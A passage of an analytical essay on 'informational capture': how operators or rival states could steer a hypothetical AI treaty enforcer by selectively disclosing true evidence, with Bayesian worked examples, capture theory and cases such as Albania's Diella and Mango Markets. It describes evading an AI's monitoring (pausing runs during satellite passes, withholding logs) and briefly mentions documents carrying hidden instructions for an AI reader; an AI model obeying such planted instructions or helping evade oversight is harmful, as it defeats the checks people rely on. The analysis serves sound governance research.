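# How interest groups could steer an unbribable AI enforcer by controlling its evidence

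## What an AI enforcer is and what it needs to be told

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the authority and the means to detect and stop breaches of a fixed set of rules. The rules might ban a class of weapon, or the training of AI models above a certain size. No global enforcer exists, and the case for one rests mostly on speculative writing about what advanced AI could make possible. The idea is attractive partly because nobody could bribe, intimidate or outlast such a system.

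Even so, it would depend on other people to learn what happens inside buildings it does not own, and many of those people would gain or lose from its decision. Informational capture means steering an enforcer by skewing its evidence, without changing its goals or paying it. Economists have studied similar problems for decades in models of persuasion and lobbying, and there is considerable field evidence on human regulators and inspectors.

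### Why rival powers might want one

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so there is nearly always a settlement that both prefer. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the two could divide what is at stake roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes this puzzle from the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. They also cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain, which is the commitment problem. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a state about to build a superweapon. It could accept payment for a promise never to use the weapon, but nothing would hold it to that promise afterwards, so its neighbour may prefer to attack now. AI itself could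 be the superweapon. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rivals who see American AI development as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action, even if the shift of power they fear is technically impossible.

Within a country, the state solves the commitment problem by punishing people who break contracts. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay that credits its idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, asks why great powers have nothing similar. The American states created an enforcer over themselves when they federated, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty for similar reasons. But rival great powers have never had an institution they would trust with the force needed to bind them. Such an enforcer would have to detect and punish defection, and also receive private information safely and verify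 it. Together, these functions would address both of Fearon's causes. The essay proposes putting an AI in charge of the weapons, arguing that its builders could plausibly guarantee that it would follow one fixed set of rules forever, which no human institution can promise.

The gains from such a deal could be large. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two powers each face an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, since 10² lies midway between 10⁰ and 10⁴. An agreed split would guarantee each of them 5,000. The deal could later break down if one side grows confident that it could take nearly everything by defecting and no stronger body can stop it. One proposed remedy is an AI system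 that enforces the terms even against the interests of the party that built it. According to the same article, these mechanisms would be relatively untested if the powers struck their deal early.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the engineering argument that an AI could keep to its rules for a very long time. Error correction keeps digital records intact, and copies in many places survive a local disaster. An institution made of AI systems could put a question to many slightly different copies and take the majority answer, which would cancel random drift in any one of them. For a hard case, it could start up a fresh copy of the original system. The paper also suggests, speculatively, that parties with different values could use such systems to enforce a compromise. It argues that all this is feasible but says little about how likely it is. It also assumes that human-level AI exists and that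 someone has worked out how to make it pursue the goals its designers intend. It treats getting AI to pursue those goals as less certain than storing information.

A central enforcer may be unnecessary, or may not be ready in time. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which no state would want to build it if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that others were not building it. Verification might then be enough, and enforcement would probably be unnecessary. *Treaty-Following AI* would distribute enforcement by having each state's own AI agents refuse orders that breach a treaty. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of a scenario for an international deal on AI, accepts the hope in *Freeing Thucydides* but expects AI enforcement to be weak when the deal has to start. Such a deal is also not close; Ferguson (2026), writing in June, found little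 sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

These objections to a single world enforcer may well be right, but the alternatives also depend on evidence. A treaty-following agent still has to determine whether an order would breach the treaty, and states that rely on verification alone still need somebody to decide what the data show.

### A narrow mandate

A narrow mandate consists of a closed list of forbidden acts and the power to detect and stop them. It carries no authority to add rules, trade them off against other goods or govern more broadly. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that a long-lived institution might preserve, alongside much broader ones such as always doing what some group of people would have wanted. The ban is easier to build because a system that prevents the use of such weapons need not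 settle every borderline case as its makers would have, provided that it stops the flagrant ones and seldom interferes with ordinary life. Rivals would presumably accept it more readily too, since each of them gives up less.

A short rule can still take many facts to apply. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The draft leaves enforcement to states, under a council that starts with the United States and China, but its central ban is the sort of rule a narrow mandate would contain. To apply it, an enforcer would have to know where the chips are, whether they are training a new model or running an existing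 one, and how many operations a training run has used over weeks or months.

The same limit also allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. After three years, a run just inside the limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations at the start. Their draft lets the parties revise the thresholds. An enforcer with fixed rules would have to either keep a limit that grows laxer every year or apply a rule against "dangerous" training and rely on somebody's assessment of what is dangerous.

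*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more general version of this difficulty. A judge restarted from its original state has not drifted, but someone has to tell it about the case, and different summaries of a complicated situation could lead to different judgments. The paper suggests giving many copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and letting the copies confer. That should catch a verdict that depends on wording or order, but it would not help if every summary drew on the same incomplete record.

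### Where its evidence would come from

On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. AMC Insights (2026), citing a Military Times investigation, says the likely cause was that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, had processed records that still classed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade. The cause is still in dispute, and Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the account is right, an outdated database entry was enough to mislead the system without anyone trying to deceive it.

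An AI enforcer would draw on four kinds of input.

| Input | Who produces it | Example for a computing facility |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer's own measurements | The enforcer, through sensors and inspections under its control | Power readings, thermal images, signals from monitored chips |
| Submitted data | The companies and states that it regulates | Chip inventories, activity logs, the declared size of each training run |
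| Threat reports | Third parties such as rival states, intelligence agencies, competitors and whistleblowers | A warning about an undeclared training run |
| Technical assessments | Laboratories, consultants, academics and standards bodies, some of them in the pay of a party with a stake | An estimate of how much training a given power reading implies |

Current proposals for verifying AI agreements mix all four. Scher and colleagues would find chips by combining mandatory reporting with state intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The Plan A scenario relies more on the operators. As *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, data centres that train AI would write basic facts such as the size of their training runs to a public database, and someone would have to be able to prove that the data centres run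 the code they claim to run.

The rows overlap. For an enforcer without its own satellites, a thermal image would be a third party's report. A power meter measures electricity, and turning kilowatt-hours into an estimate of training requires a technical assessment. So even an enforcer with excellent instruments would rely on outsiders to interpret some of the readings.

Some of these suppliers would have strong motives to mislead and a lot of money to spend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for the possibility that states will spend billions of dollars to evade verification. Accusers could mislead too, and some would do so in good faith. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

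### The facility example

Suppose a large computing facility is suspected of a banned training run. Its operator says the chips are only serving existing models to customers, but a rival state says they are training a new one. The enforcer must either shut the facility or leave it open. Closure need not involve force, since under Plan A the chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt them. Whether or not the facility is breaking the rule, the operator wants it open and the rival wants it shut. Both are interested parties, meaning they gain or lose by the decision and can supply evidence about it. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

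The enforcer's prior, the probability it assigns to a breach before seeing new evidence, is 0.3. Its posterior is the probability it assigns after seeing a piece of evidence. It shuts the facility if the posterior reaches 0.5, its action threshold.

Bayes' rule leads from the prior to the posterior. It needs two further numbers: how often the evidence would turn up if there were a breach, and how often it would turn up if there were none. Say that the enforcer's meter shows a power draw that stays flat day and night. Suppose that 80 per cent of facilities with a banned run show this pattern, and 20 per cent of lawful ones do. Now picture 100 facilities like this one. Thirty are in breach, and 24 of those show the flat pattern. Seventy are lawful, and 14 of those show it as well. Of the 38 facilities with a flat draw, 24 are in breach:

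posterior = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

That is over the threshold, and the enforcer shuts the facility.

The same calculation is quicker using odds. The prior odds of a breach are 3 to 7. The flat draw is four times as likely with a breach as without one, so the odds become 12 to 7. Evidence that is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely with a breach as without one would bring the odds exactly to even. The enforcer leaves the facility open if its only evidence is weaker than that.

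The meter supplies only the reading, and the 80 and 20 per cent come from a study of how such facilities behave. If a different study found the flat pattern at 40 per cent of lawful facilities, the posterior would be 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, and the facility would stay open on the same reading. An operator could therefore benefit greatly from the choice of study without tampering with the meter.

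The threshold comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the cost of shutting a lawful facility and M the cost of missing a breach, and count correct decisions as free. If the probability of a breach is q, closure has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W, and leaving the facility open has an expected cost of q × M. Closure is the cheaper course once q × M exceeds (1 − q) × W, which happens when q is greater than

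W / (W + M)

If a missed breach and a wrongful closure are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed breach were nine times as bad as a wrongful closure, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and the enforcer would shut the facility on its prior alone. If a wrongful closure were four times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and the flat power draw would not be enough evidence to shut it.

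Treating the two errors as equally bad is a simplification, and most people who want such a ban would reject it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, which supports a low threshold. But a single run over the limit is unlikely to cause extinction, and shutting a great power's lawful facility might wreck the agreement that the enforcer exists to protect. A real enforcer would also have milder options, such as ordering another inspection, and each would need its own threshold.

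The threshold determines which side has to persuade the enforcer. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the facility stays open by default, so the rival needs evidence about 2.3 times as likely from a facility in breach as from a lawful one, while the operator only has to keep the posterior below 0.5. If the threshold is 0.1, the operator has to persuade the enforcer, with evidence nearly four times as likely from a lawful facility as from one in breach.

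## What informational capture is, and the argument that it could happen

Informational capture occurs when the operator or its rival skews the evidence to get the decision it wants, rather than trying to persuade the enforcer honestly by showing everything it has. Either party could do this by forging documents or by carefully selecting true ones.

### A test for capture

An interested party has captured a decision if its actions skewed the evidence and the enforcer would have decided differently on an unskewed sample, meaning evidence chosen without regard to which side it helped. The comparison holds fixed the enforcer, its rule, its threshold and the amount of evidence it can examine.

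Suppose the suspected facility keeps an activity log for each of its twelve halls, and the enforcer has time to read three. In a facility with a banned run, three quarters of the logs show a pattern typical of training, while in a lawful one only a quarter do. A log with the pattern therefore triples the odds of a breach, and a log without it cuts them to a third. This facility is in breach and nine of its logs show the pattern, so the operator hands over the other three. If the enforcer takes them for a random draw, it divides its prior odds of 3 to 7 by 27, which gives odds of 1 to 63, or a probability below 0.02, and the facility stays open. If the enforcer had drawn three logs at random, it would have had an 87 per cent chance of finding the pattern in at least two. Even two logs with the pattern and one without would have raised the odds to 9 to 7, enough to shut the facility.

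Every log in the example is genuine, yet the operator has cut the chance of closure from 87 per cent to zero by picking which logs the enforcer sees. An enforcer told who picked the logs should give them less weight, and the next section examines how far that can protect it.

The test compares the enforcer's decision with the one it would have made from an unskewed sample, not with the one it would have made if the group had submitted nothing. Honest lobbying therefore need not count as capture. If the operator of a lawful facility volunteers a record that the enforcer would never have found, and the record changes the enforcer's decision, the operator has influenced the decision and improved it. A fair sample that included such records would have led to the same decision.

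Some captured decisions are also correct. If three of a lawful facility's twelve logs happen to show the training pattern, a random draw would include at least two of those three about 13 per cent of the time, and the enforcer would wrongly shut the facility. An operator who hands over clean logs prevents that mistake. The test still counts the decision in those cases as captured, because it depends on how the enforcer reached the decision, not on whether the decision was right.

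The test is hard to apply because usually nobody has the unskewed sample. The enforcer would have used it if it could. Investigators might reconstruct it later from seized records or a surprise inspection. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned against the shortcut of inferring capture from who benefits. In a 2004 article, Carpenter modelled a drug regulator that no company had captured and found that its decisions could still protect established producers. Carpenter later asked anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Similarly, the facility in the example stays open by default, which benefits the operator even if the operator has done nothing.

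Researchers who study actual lobbying have not solved this problem either. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reviews the recent evidence on lobbying through both deals and information. The main unresolved questions it lists include how to account for lobbying's effect on the policies governments adopt, and how far those policies depart from the interests of the general public.

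### Capture by payment

Economists usually mean some kind of deal when they write about capture. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, set out what became the standard model. It has three layers: a political principal (Congress), an agency, and a firm that the agency supervises. Congress does not know the firm's costs, so a firm with low costs can pass for one with high costs and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. The agency sometimes learns the true cost and sometimes learns nothing. It can prove what it has learned but cannot invent a finding, so it can help the firm only by claiming to have found nothing. The firm will pay for that silence, up to the rent it would otherwise lose.

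Suppose the rent is 10 and secrecy wastes half of any side payment, so that a bribe costing the firm 10 is worth 5 to the agency. Congress can then keep the agency honest by paying it slightly more than 5 for each finding it reports. Congress can also shrink the rent, which leaves the firm less to protect. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the published version, treats reducing the stakes in this way as the organisational response to the threat of capture. This weakens regulated firms' incentives, because they keep a smaller share of any saving they make. Another result is that an interest group has more power when its interest lies in inefficient regulation, where the inefficiency comes from the industry knowing things that Congress does not.

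If the agency accepts no payment, this kind of capture disappears, because the agency reports whatever it finds. But in the model, the agency's chance of finding something is fixed. If the firm could instead lower that chance from 60 per cent to 20 per cent by keeping accounts that hardly anybody can follow, it would keep its rent of 10 in a further 40 per cent of cases. The bad accounts would be worth 4 to the firm on average, however honest the agency is.

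An AI enforcer might also take the place of Congress in this model, with human inspectors, technicians and analysts in the place of the agency. The operator could still pay them to report nothing. A bribe to an inspector counts as informational capture of the enforcer, since the enforcer gets no money and only its evidence changes. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer promising regulators a lucrative future job to paying them cash, because people can see whether it hires those who were lenient, which makes the promise credible. An AI enforcer's inspectors might want such a job, even though the AI has no use for one.

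Laffont and Tirole's two remedies apply fairly directly to the inspectors. The enforcer could reward inspectors for findings, although that would give them a reason to find too much. Reducing the operator's stake is harder, because evading a ban on dangerous AI might give the operator a decisive lead over a rival, which no penalty would take away.

### Shared outlook and tampering

A regulator can favour an industry without any deal, because its staff have come to see things as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture and traces it to shared identity, status and personal relationships. An AI enforcer that restarts from a fixed copy would not form relationships with people in the industry, but it could start out with the industry's outlook if its training data contained enough of the industry's writing. It would then weigh evidence in the industry's favour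 even if it were given a fair sample.

Tampering means changing the enforcer itself, for instance by altering its code, its rules or the software in its sensors. An operator who hides hot chips under a cooled roof has skewed the evidence, while one who reprograms the enforcer's thermal camera has tampered with the enforcer. Submitting a document with hidden instructions for an AI reader to obey is also tampering, even if the document is presented as evidence, because the instructions change what the enforcer does without giving it any reason to believe something new. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the similar term "information capture" more narrowly, to mean giving a regulator more material than it can handle.

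### Whether a ban on payment shifts effort into evidence

If interest groups cannot pay an enforcer, they might spend the money on evidence instead. Economic theory gives this guess some support. *Informational Lobbying and Political Contributions* (Bennedsen and Feldmann, 2000) models groups that can offer a politician contributions, search for favourable information, or do both. If a group searches but has nothing to show, the politician may suspect that it found bad news, and will then want a larger contribution before siding with it. The paper finds that an extreme group may do best to forgo the search and rely on contributions alone.

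An enforcer that accepts no payments removes both the option of paying instead of searching and the indirect cost of searching. It seems fair to infer from the model that groups would then search more, including the extreme groups that would otherwise only have paid.

Dahm and Porteiro's *Informational Lobbying under the Shadow of Political Pressure* (2005) weakens the inference. They show that the mere availability of political pressure can stop a group from providing any information, in which case removing the pressure should lead the group to provide some. But they also find conditions under which the two are complements, so that a group uses more of one when it uses more of the other. Removing the pressure might then reduce the information provided as well.

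More spending on evidence can help the enforcer. A company that stops bribing officials and instead commissions an honest study of its own power use may tell the enforcer something it needs to know. How worrying the substitution is therefore depends on how easily groups can use the extra money to skew the evidence. Neither model was built to describe a world enforcer facing rival states.

### The argument

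The argument that informational capture could happen to an unbribable enforcer has five premises:

1. The enforcer acts on its beliefs about who is breaking the rule.
2. Those beliefs rest partly on inputs that it does not produce.
3. Some of the suppliers of those inputs gain or lose by its decision.
4. The suppliers can skew the inputs without lying.
5. The enforcer cannot fully correct for the skew.

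If all five premises hold, interested parties can change some of the enforcer's decisions, though the argument doesn't show how many or how badly. Premise 4 matters because a supplier who had to lie would risk the enforcer catching and punishing the lie. A defender of the enforcer would probably attack premise 5, since an intelligent system ought to know that its informants are biased. This section tests only the first three premises, and the following sections examine premises 4 and 5.

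A designer could try to make enforcement independent of what the enforcer believes. If every advanced chip were built so that it could not take part in a run above the limit, nobody would have to judge whether a given run broke the rule, and an operator would have to tamper with the chips instead of skewing the evidence about them. But such a lock works only on the chips that have it, and somebody still has to judge whether there are chips without it. A mechanical trigger, such as closing any facility whose power draw passes a fixed level, also removes the need for judgment. This probably makes matters worse, because an operator who knows the level can stay just below it, and the enforcer could not consider other signs.

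The enforcer depends on outside inputs to varying degrees. After the flat power reading in the facility example, the odds of a breach are 12 to 7. The operator can bring them below even with any evidence more than about 1.7 times as likely from a lawful facility as from one in breach. If the enforcer then makes its own inspection and finds something 20 times as likely in a facility with a banned run as in one without, the odds rise to about 34 to 1, and the operator needs evidence more than 34 times as likely from a lawful facility. Outsiders therefore have the most influence over doubtful cases, so an operator planning a breach would try to make its own case doubtful.

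The operator and the rival state plainly have a stake in the enforcer's decisions. A university laboratory may have none, or may depend on one side for its funding. A stake does no harm when the supplier benefits from the enforcer learning the truth. The operator of a lawful facility wants the enforcer to know that it is lawful, and a rival that has found a real breach wants the enforcer to see it. The danger comes from a supplier who wants a decision that the full evidence would not support. Since both great powers would have a large stake in the enforcer's decisions, it is very likely that some supplier would want this.

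It would be safer to reject the premise about stakes if several people with nothing to gain reported each fact to the enforcer. Even then, each of them would have employees, and only the operator knows some of the facts.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as the world's first AI minister, responsible for public tenders. Rama promised tenders entirely free of corruption, partly because Diella has no cousins, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025). The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi objected that a corrupt system could supply manipulated data or set filters on what Diella must not see, in which case Diella would "merely legitimize old corruption with new software". Supplying manipulated data would be informational capture. So would a filter that held back documents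 before they reached Diella, but a filter inside Diella would be tampering.

Procurement would give interest groups many ways to control an AI's evidence. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, the plan was for Diella to help draft the terms of each contract, set eligibility criteria, fix price limits and check that bidders' documents are complete and valid, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations. Three bidders could agree in advance which of them will win, with the other two bidding high. Each file would be complete and each price a real offer, so a check of the paperwork would find nothing wrong. Erjon Curraj, an expert in digital transformation, told Arab News that a system with poor data could miss signs of collusion. An official could also describe the government's needs so that only one company fits them, and Diella would draft the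 criteria to match.

Three months after the announcement, prosecutors moved against the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and runs Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that investigators suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make the victim drop appeals against AKSHI tenders.

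None of this shows that anyone captured Diella. The charges concern the agency's tenders, not the data that Diella receives, and IntelliNews notes that the tenders at issue did not include Diella's development. In August 2026 prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, the former director was still under investigation on 3 November, but the High Court had by then replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the police. Stories that Diella took a bribe are not credible. Tirana Times found that the sources for earlier reports included a post by Evgeny Popov, a Russian television host and legislator whom the European Union and the United States have sanctioned for spreading disinformation.

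Diella has also had very little power for anyone to capture. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. The government has not said what data the system uses. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Diella was still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it decided anything on its own. Rama said in November 2026 that a second avatar, Gjoni, would soon join it in procurement. But humans would still make the decisions, and losing bidders could check the process by hand, Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reported.

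So there is no decision to apply the counterfactual test to. But the case is still relevant to the premises about inputs and stakes. AKSHI oversees Diella and, as Shehu points out, also manages public databases, state computer systems and procurement processes. If the accusations are true, people with a direct interest in who won the tenders held senior posts at the agency in charge of the records. The fact that Diella has no relatives to favour would have done little to stop them. It might even have helped them, since U4, a centre that studies corruption, warns that people's readiness to rely on automated decisions can conceal corruption.

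### Contracts that depend on outside data

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when its conditions are met. It resembles an incorruptible enforcer in the narrow sense that nobody can pay it to make an exception. It can't access data from outside the blockchain on its own, so it relies on outside feeds, called oracles, for prices and news.

Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran on such contracts and let customers borrow against the value of their accounts. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts there to take both sides of a bet on the price of the platform's own token, covering roughly 480 million tokens at about 4 cents each. Eisenberg then bought the token on the outside exchanges that supplied the platform's price feed. Because few people traded the token, these purchases briefly raised its price to about 90 cents. The account that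 had bet on a rise showed a paper profit of more than 400 million dollars, and the contracts let Eisenberg borrow about 110 million dollars of other people's deposits against it.

The feed had correctly reported real trades, and Eisenberg had not changed the platform's code. The contracts would not have issued the loans if they had used the average price over the previous week, or a price that excluded Eisenberg's own purchases. This makes the episode a fairly clear case of informational capture and supports the premise that suppliers can skew inputs without lying. A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the convictions in May 2025, in part because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false representation to the platform.

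An AI enforcer would be much harder to fool in this way. The contracts applied a formula, whereas an enforcer with any sense of how prices behave would have doubted a twentyfold rise within an hour and waited. But the same method, changing what an instrument measures, could be used against an enforcer. For example, an operator could pause a training run while a satellite passes overhead.

Polymarket, a betting site, also needs someone to decide what happened before it can settle a bet. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and anyone can dispute it. If the dispute continues, holders of a token called UMA vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. In March 2025 they settled a bet of about $7 million by voting that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries did not sign one until the end of April. One large holder had reportedly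 cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users expected but declined to refund them.

If that holder had money on the outcome, this was informational capture, because the contract paid out on an interested party's report. Critics alleged this, but a suspicious result does not establish it, for the reason Carpenter gives. The other well-known dispute of 2025 is even less clearly a case of capture. Bettors had staked well over 100 million dollars on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Zelensky appeared in a black jacket that several news organisations called a suit, but the voters decided it was not one. Everybody had seen the same photographs and disagreed about what the word "suit" covers, so a fairer sample of evidence would not have settled the dispute. An enforcer with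 a rule against "dangerous" training would face similar disputes.

A later episode raises doubts about suppliers with no stake of their own. In November 2025 some Polymarket bets on the war in Ukraine depended on an online map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad around the time one of these bets came due, and the institute later said that someone had made an unauthorised edit. No one has proved who gained from the edit or whether that was its purpose. But the institute had no evident interest in the bet, so an enforcer that checked only whether organisations had conflicts of interest would have trusted its map.

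### Error without capture

If outdated records in the Maven targeting platform caused the strike on the school in Minab, the strike was an error rather than informational capture, which requires an interested party behind the skewed evidence. A current record would very likely have changed the decision, as a fairer price would have in the Mango Markets case. But nothing in that account of the strike suggests that anybody kept the record out of date because they wanted the school destroyed.

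People harmed by a mistake may not believe it was an accident. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists, the CIA blamed outdated maps, and Beijing rejected the explanation. If an AI enforcer shut down a great power's lawful facility because of an outdated record, that power would probably suspect its rival. The enforcer could answer that suspicion only if it had kept track of who supplied each record and when.

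The two problems also need different remedies. Updating records more often should reduce errors like the one in Minab, because the school did not change in response to its database entry. But an operator or a rival state would learn how the new updates worked and start skewing them.

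## Withholding true evidence, and when suspicion defeats it

The operator who handed over three clean logs was relying on the enforcer not to ask about the other nine. Activity logs are verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake, because the enforcer can check whatever it is shown. Withholding evidence is also safer than falsifying it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) notes that experts falsify data less often than they hide or delay it, and that falsification typically brings harsher penalties. But an enforcer that knows what evidence a party could have shown can draw conclusions from what is missing, and under some conditions the party then gains nothing by withholding.

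### How silence unravels

Suppose auditors grade each facility's risk from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), and all five grades are equally common. Only the operator receives the certificate stating the grade, which it can show to the enforcer or withhold. The higher the enforcer believes the grade to be, the more tightly it restricts the facility, so every operator wants the enforcer to believe its grade is low.

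If all operators kept quiet, the enforcer would assume that a silent facility was average, at level 3. Operators at level 1 or 2 would do better by showing their certificates. Once they do, only levels 3, 4 and 5 are silent, with an average of 4, so the operator at level 3 also gains by disclosing. That leaves levels 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so the operator at level 4 discloses too. The enforcer now assumes that a silent facility is at level 5, and an operator at that level gains nothing by keeping quiet. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen at once if the enforcer and the operators can all follow the argument.

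Suspicion defeats vague statements in the same way. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or state a minimum, but may not lie. Buyers should assume an unlabelled box is empty and a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If an operator states only that its training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations, the enforcer should assume the run came very close to that number.

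Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom suggests that such models also fit a firm trying to influence its regulator.

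Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An enforcer that reads three of the twelve logs, and knows that the operator picked them, should reason in much the same way. Even a facility with a banned run has three clean logs to show, so seeing three clean logs is no evidence either way, and the enforcer's probability of a breach stays at 0.3. The enforcer is not misled into a probability below 0.02, but it still leaves the facility open. If it had time to read a fourth log, it could tell whether there was a breach, because a lawful facility has nine clean logs and one in breach has only three.

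### What the enforcer has to know

Unravelling works if the enforcer knows that the party has the evidence, which decision the party wants, and that disclosing the evidence would cost the party nothing. Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and that labels are free to print and to check. Milgrom admits that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests relaxing this by making the amount of data uncertain, but does not pursue the idea.

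Uncertainty about what a party wants can make its silence worthless as evidence. Suppose a laboratory knows for certain whether the facility is in breach, and is secretly funded by either the operator or the rival state, with equal probability. It publishes only a clean finding if the operator is paying, and only an incriminating one if the rival is. The laboratory is therefore silent half the time whether or not there is a breach, so the enforcer learns nothing from the silence, and half of all breaches escape. If the enforcer knew who was paying, it would learn the truth every time.

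Disclosing evidence also often harms the party that holds it. A rival state might have satellite images of the facility but refuse to show them because they would reveal how good its satellites are. An operator's logs might expose its customers' business or its own methods. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats the usual obstacles to disclosure as a single cost that only the firm can observe. It proves that firms disclose less as these obstacles grow, and more as outsiders become less certain about the underlying facts.

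Unravelling also requires that whoever holds the evidence gain from every improvement in the other side's opinion. The sellers in these models do, because a buyer with a better opinion pays a higher price or orders more. But when an enforcer can only shut a facility or leave it open, a lawful operator gains nothing from a better opinion if the facility would stay open anyway. If nobody showed any logs, the enforcer would stay at its prior of 0.3 and leave every facility open, so lawful operators would have no reason to disclose their logs first and the unravelling would never start.

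*Informational lobbying* (Herlem and Swank, 2012) models a yes-or-no decision of this kind and finds that an interest group can sometimes get its way by saying nothing, or by revealing one part of a two-part issue, even though the decision maker knows that the group is fully informed. Suppose two safety tests each give a facility a score between −10 and 10, with all scores equally likely. The enforcer wants the facility open only if the scores add up to more than 0, while the operator wants it open if they add up to more than −6. An operator with a 4 and a −9 shows only the 4. If every operator with a 4 on that test does the same, the hidden score could be anything in the range and averages 0, so the enforcer expects a total of 4 and leaves the facility open, although the true total is −5. If operators with good second scores showed them, the enforcer would have reason to suspect those who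 didn't, but they gain nothing by doing so because their facilities stay open anyway.

A decision maker can prevent this by refusing to approve anything until it has seen both parts. In Herlem and Swank's model, the group then reveals everything whenever the results are good enough, and the decision maker never errs. They also find that a group can manipulate the decision maker only if their preferences do not differ greatly. An operator who wants to stay open no matter what should therefore find the enforcer harder to manipulate than would a fairly responsible operator who tolerates somewhat more risk than the enforcer does. An enforcer could also encourage disclosure by rewarding it in small steps, for instance by inspecting a facility less often after each clean log.

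### When the records might not exist

An enforcer may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Herlem and Swank mention the painkiller rofecoxib, which American regulators authorised in 1999 and Merck withdrew in 2004 over concerns about heart risks, after more than 80 million people had taken it. Documents released in lawsuits later showed that Merck had at first withheld evidence about deaths. Regulators can hardly be suspicious that an analysis is missing if they do not know the company has done one.

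The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled this doubt in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which asked why managers withhold forecasts and other information that would move the share price without affecting what the firm earns. One answer is that investors do not know whether the managers have any information. Those with bad evidence can stay silent and pass for good types who have none, as *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises the result. Jung and Kwon developed the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), where investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding something, and managers disclose only part of the time.

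In the facility example, let the logs be complete, so that they settle whether there was a breach. Suppose that 60 per cent of facilities keep logs, whether or not they are in breach, and that the enforcer cannot tell which ones do. Showing clean logs spares an operator some inspections, so lawful operators who have logs show them. Operators in breach hide theirs. Out of 100 facilities, all 30 in breach are silent. Of the 70 lawful ones, 42 show their logs and the other 28 have nothing to show. The enforcer faces 58 silent facilities, of which 30 are in breach:

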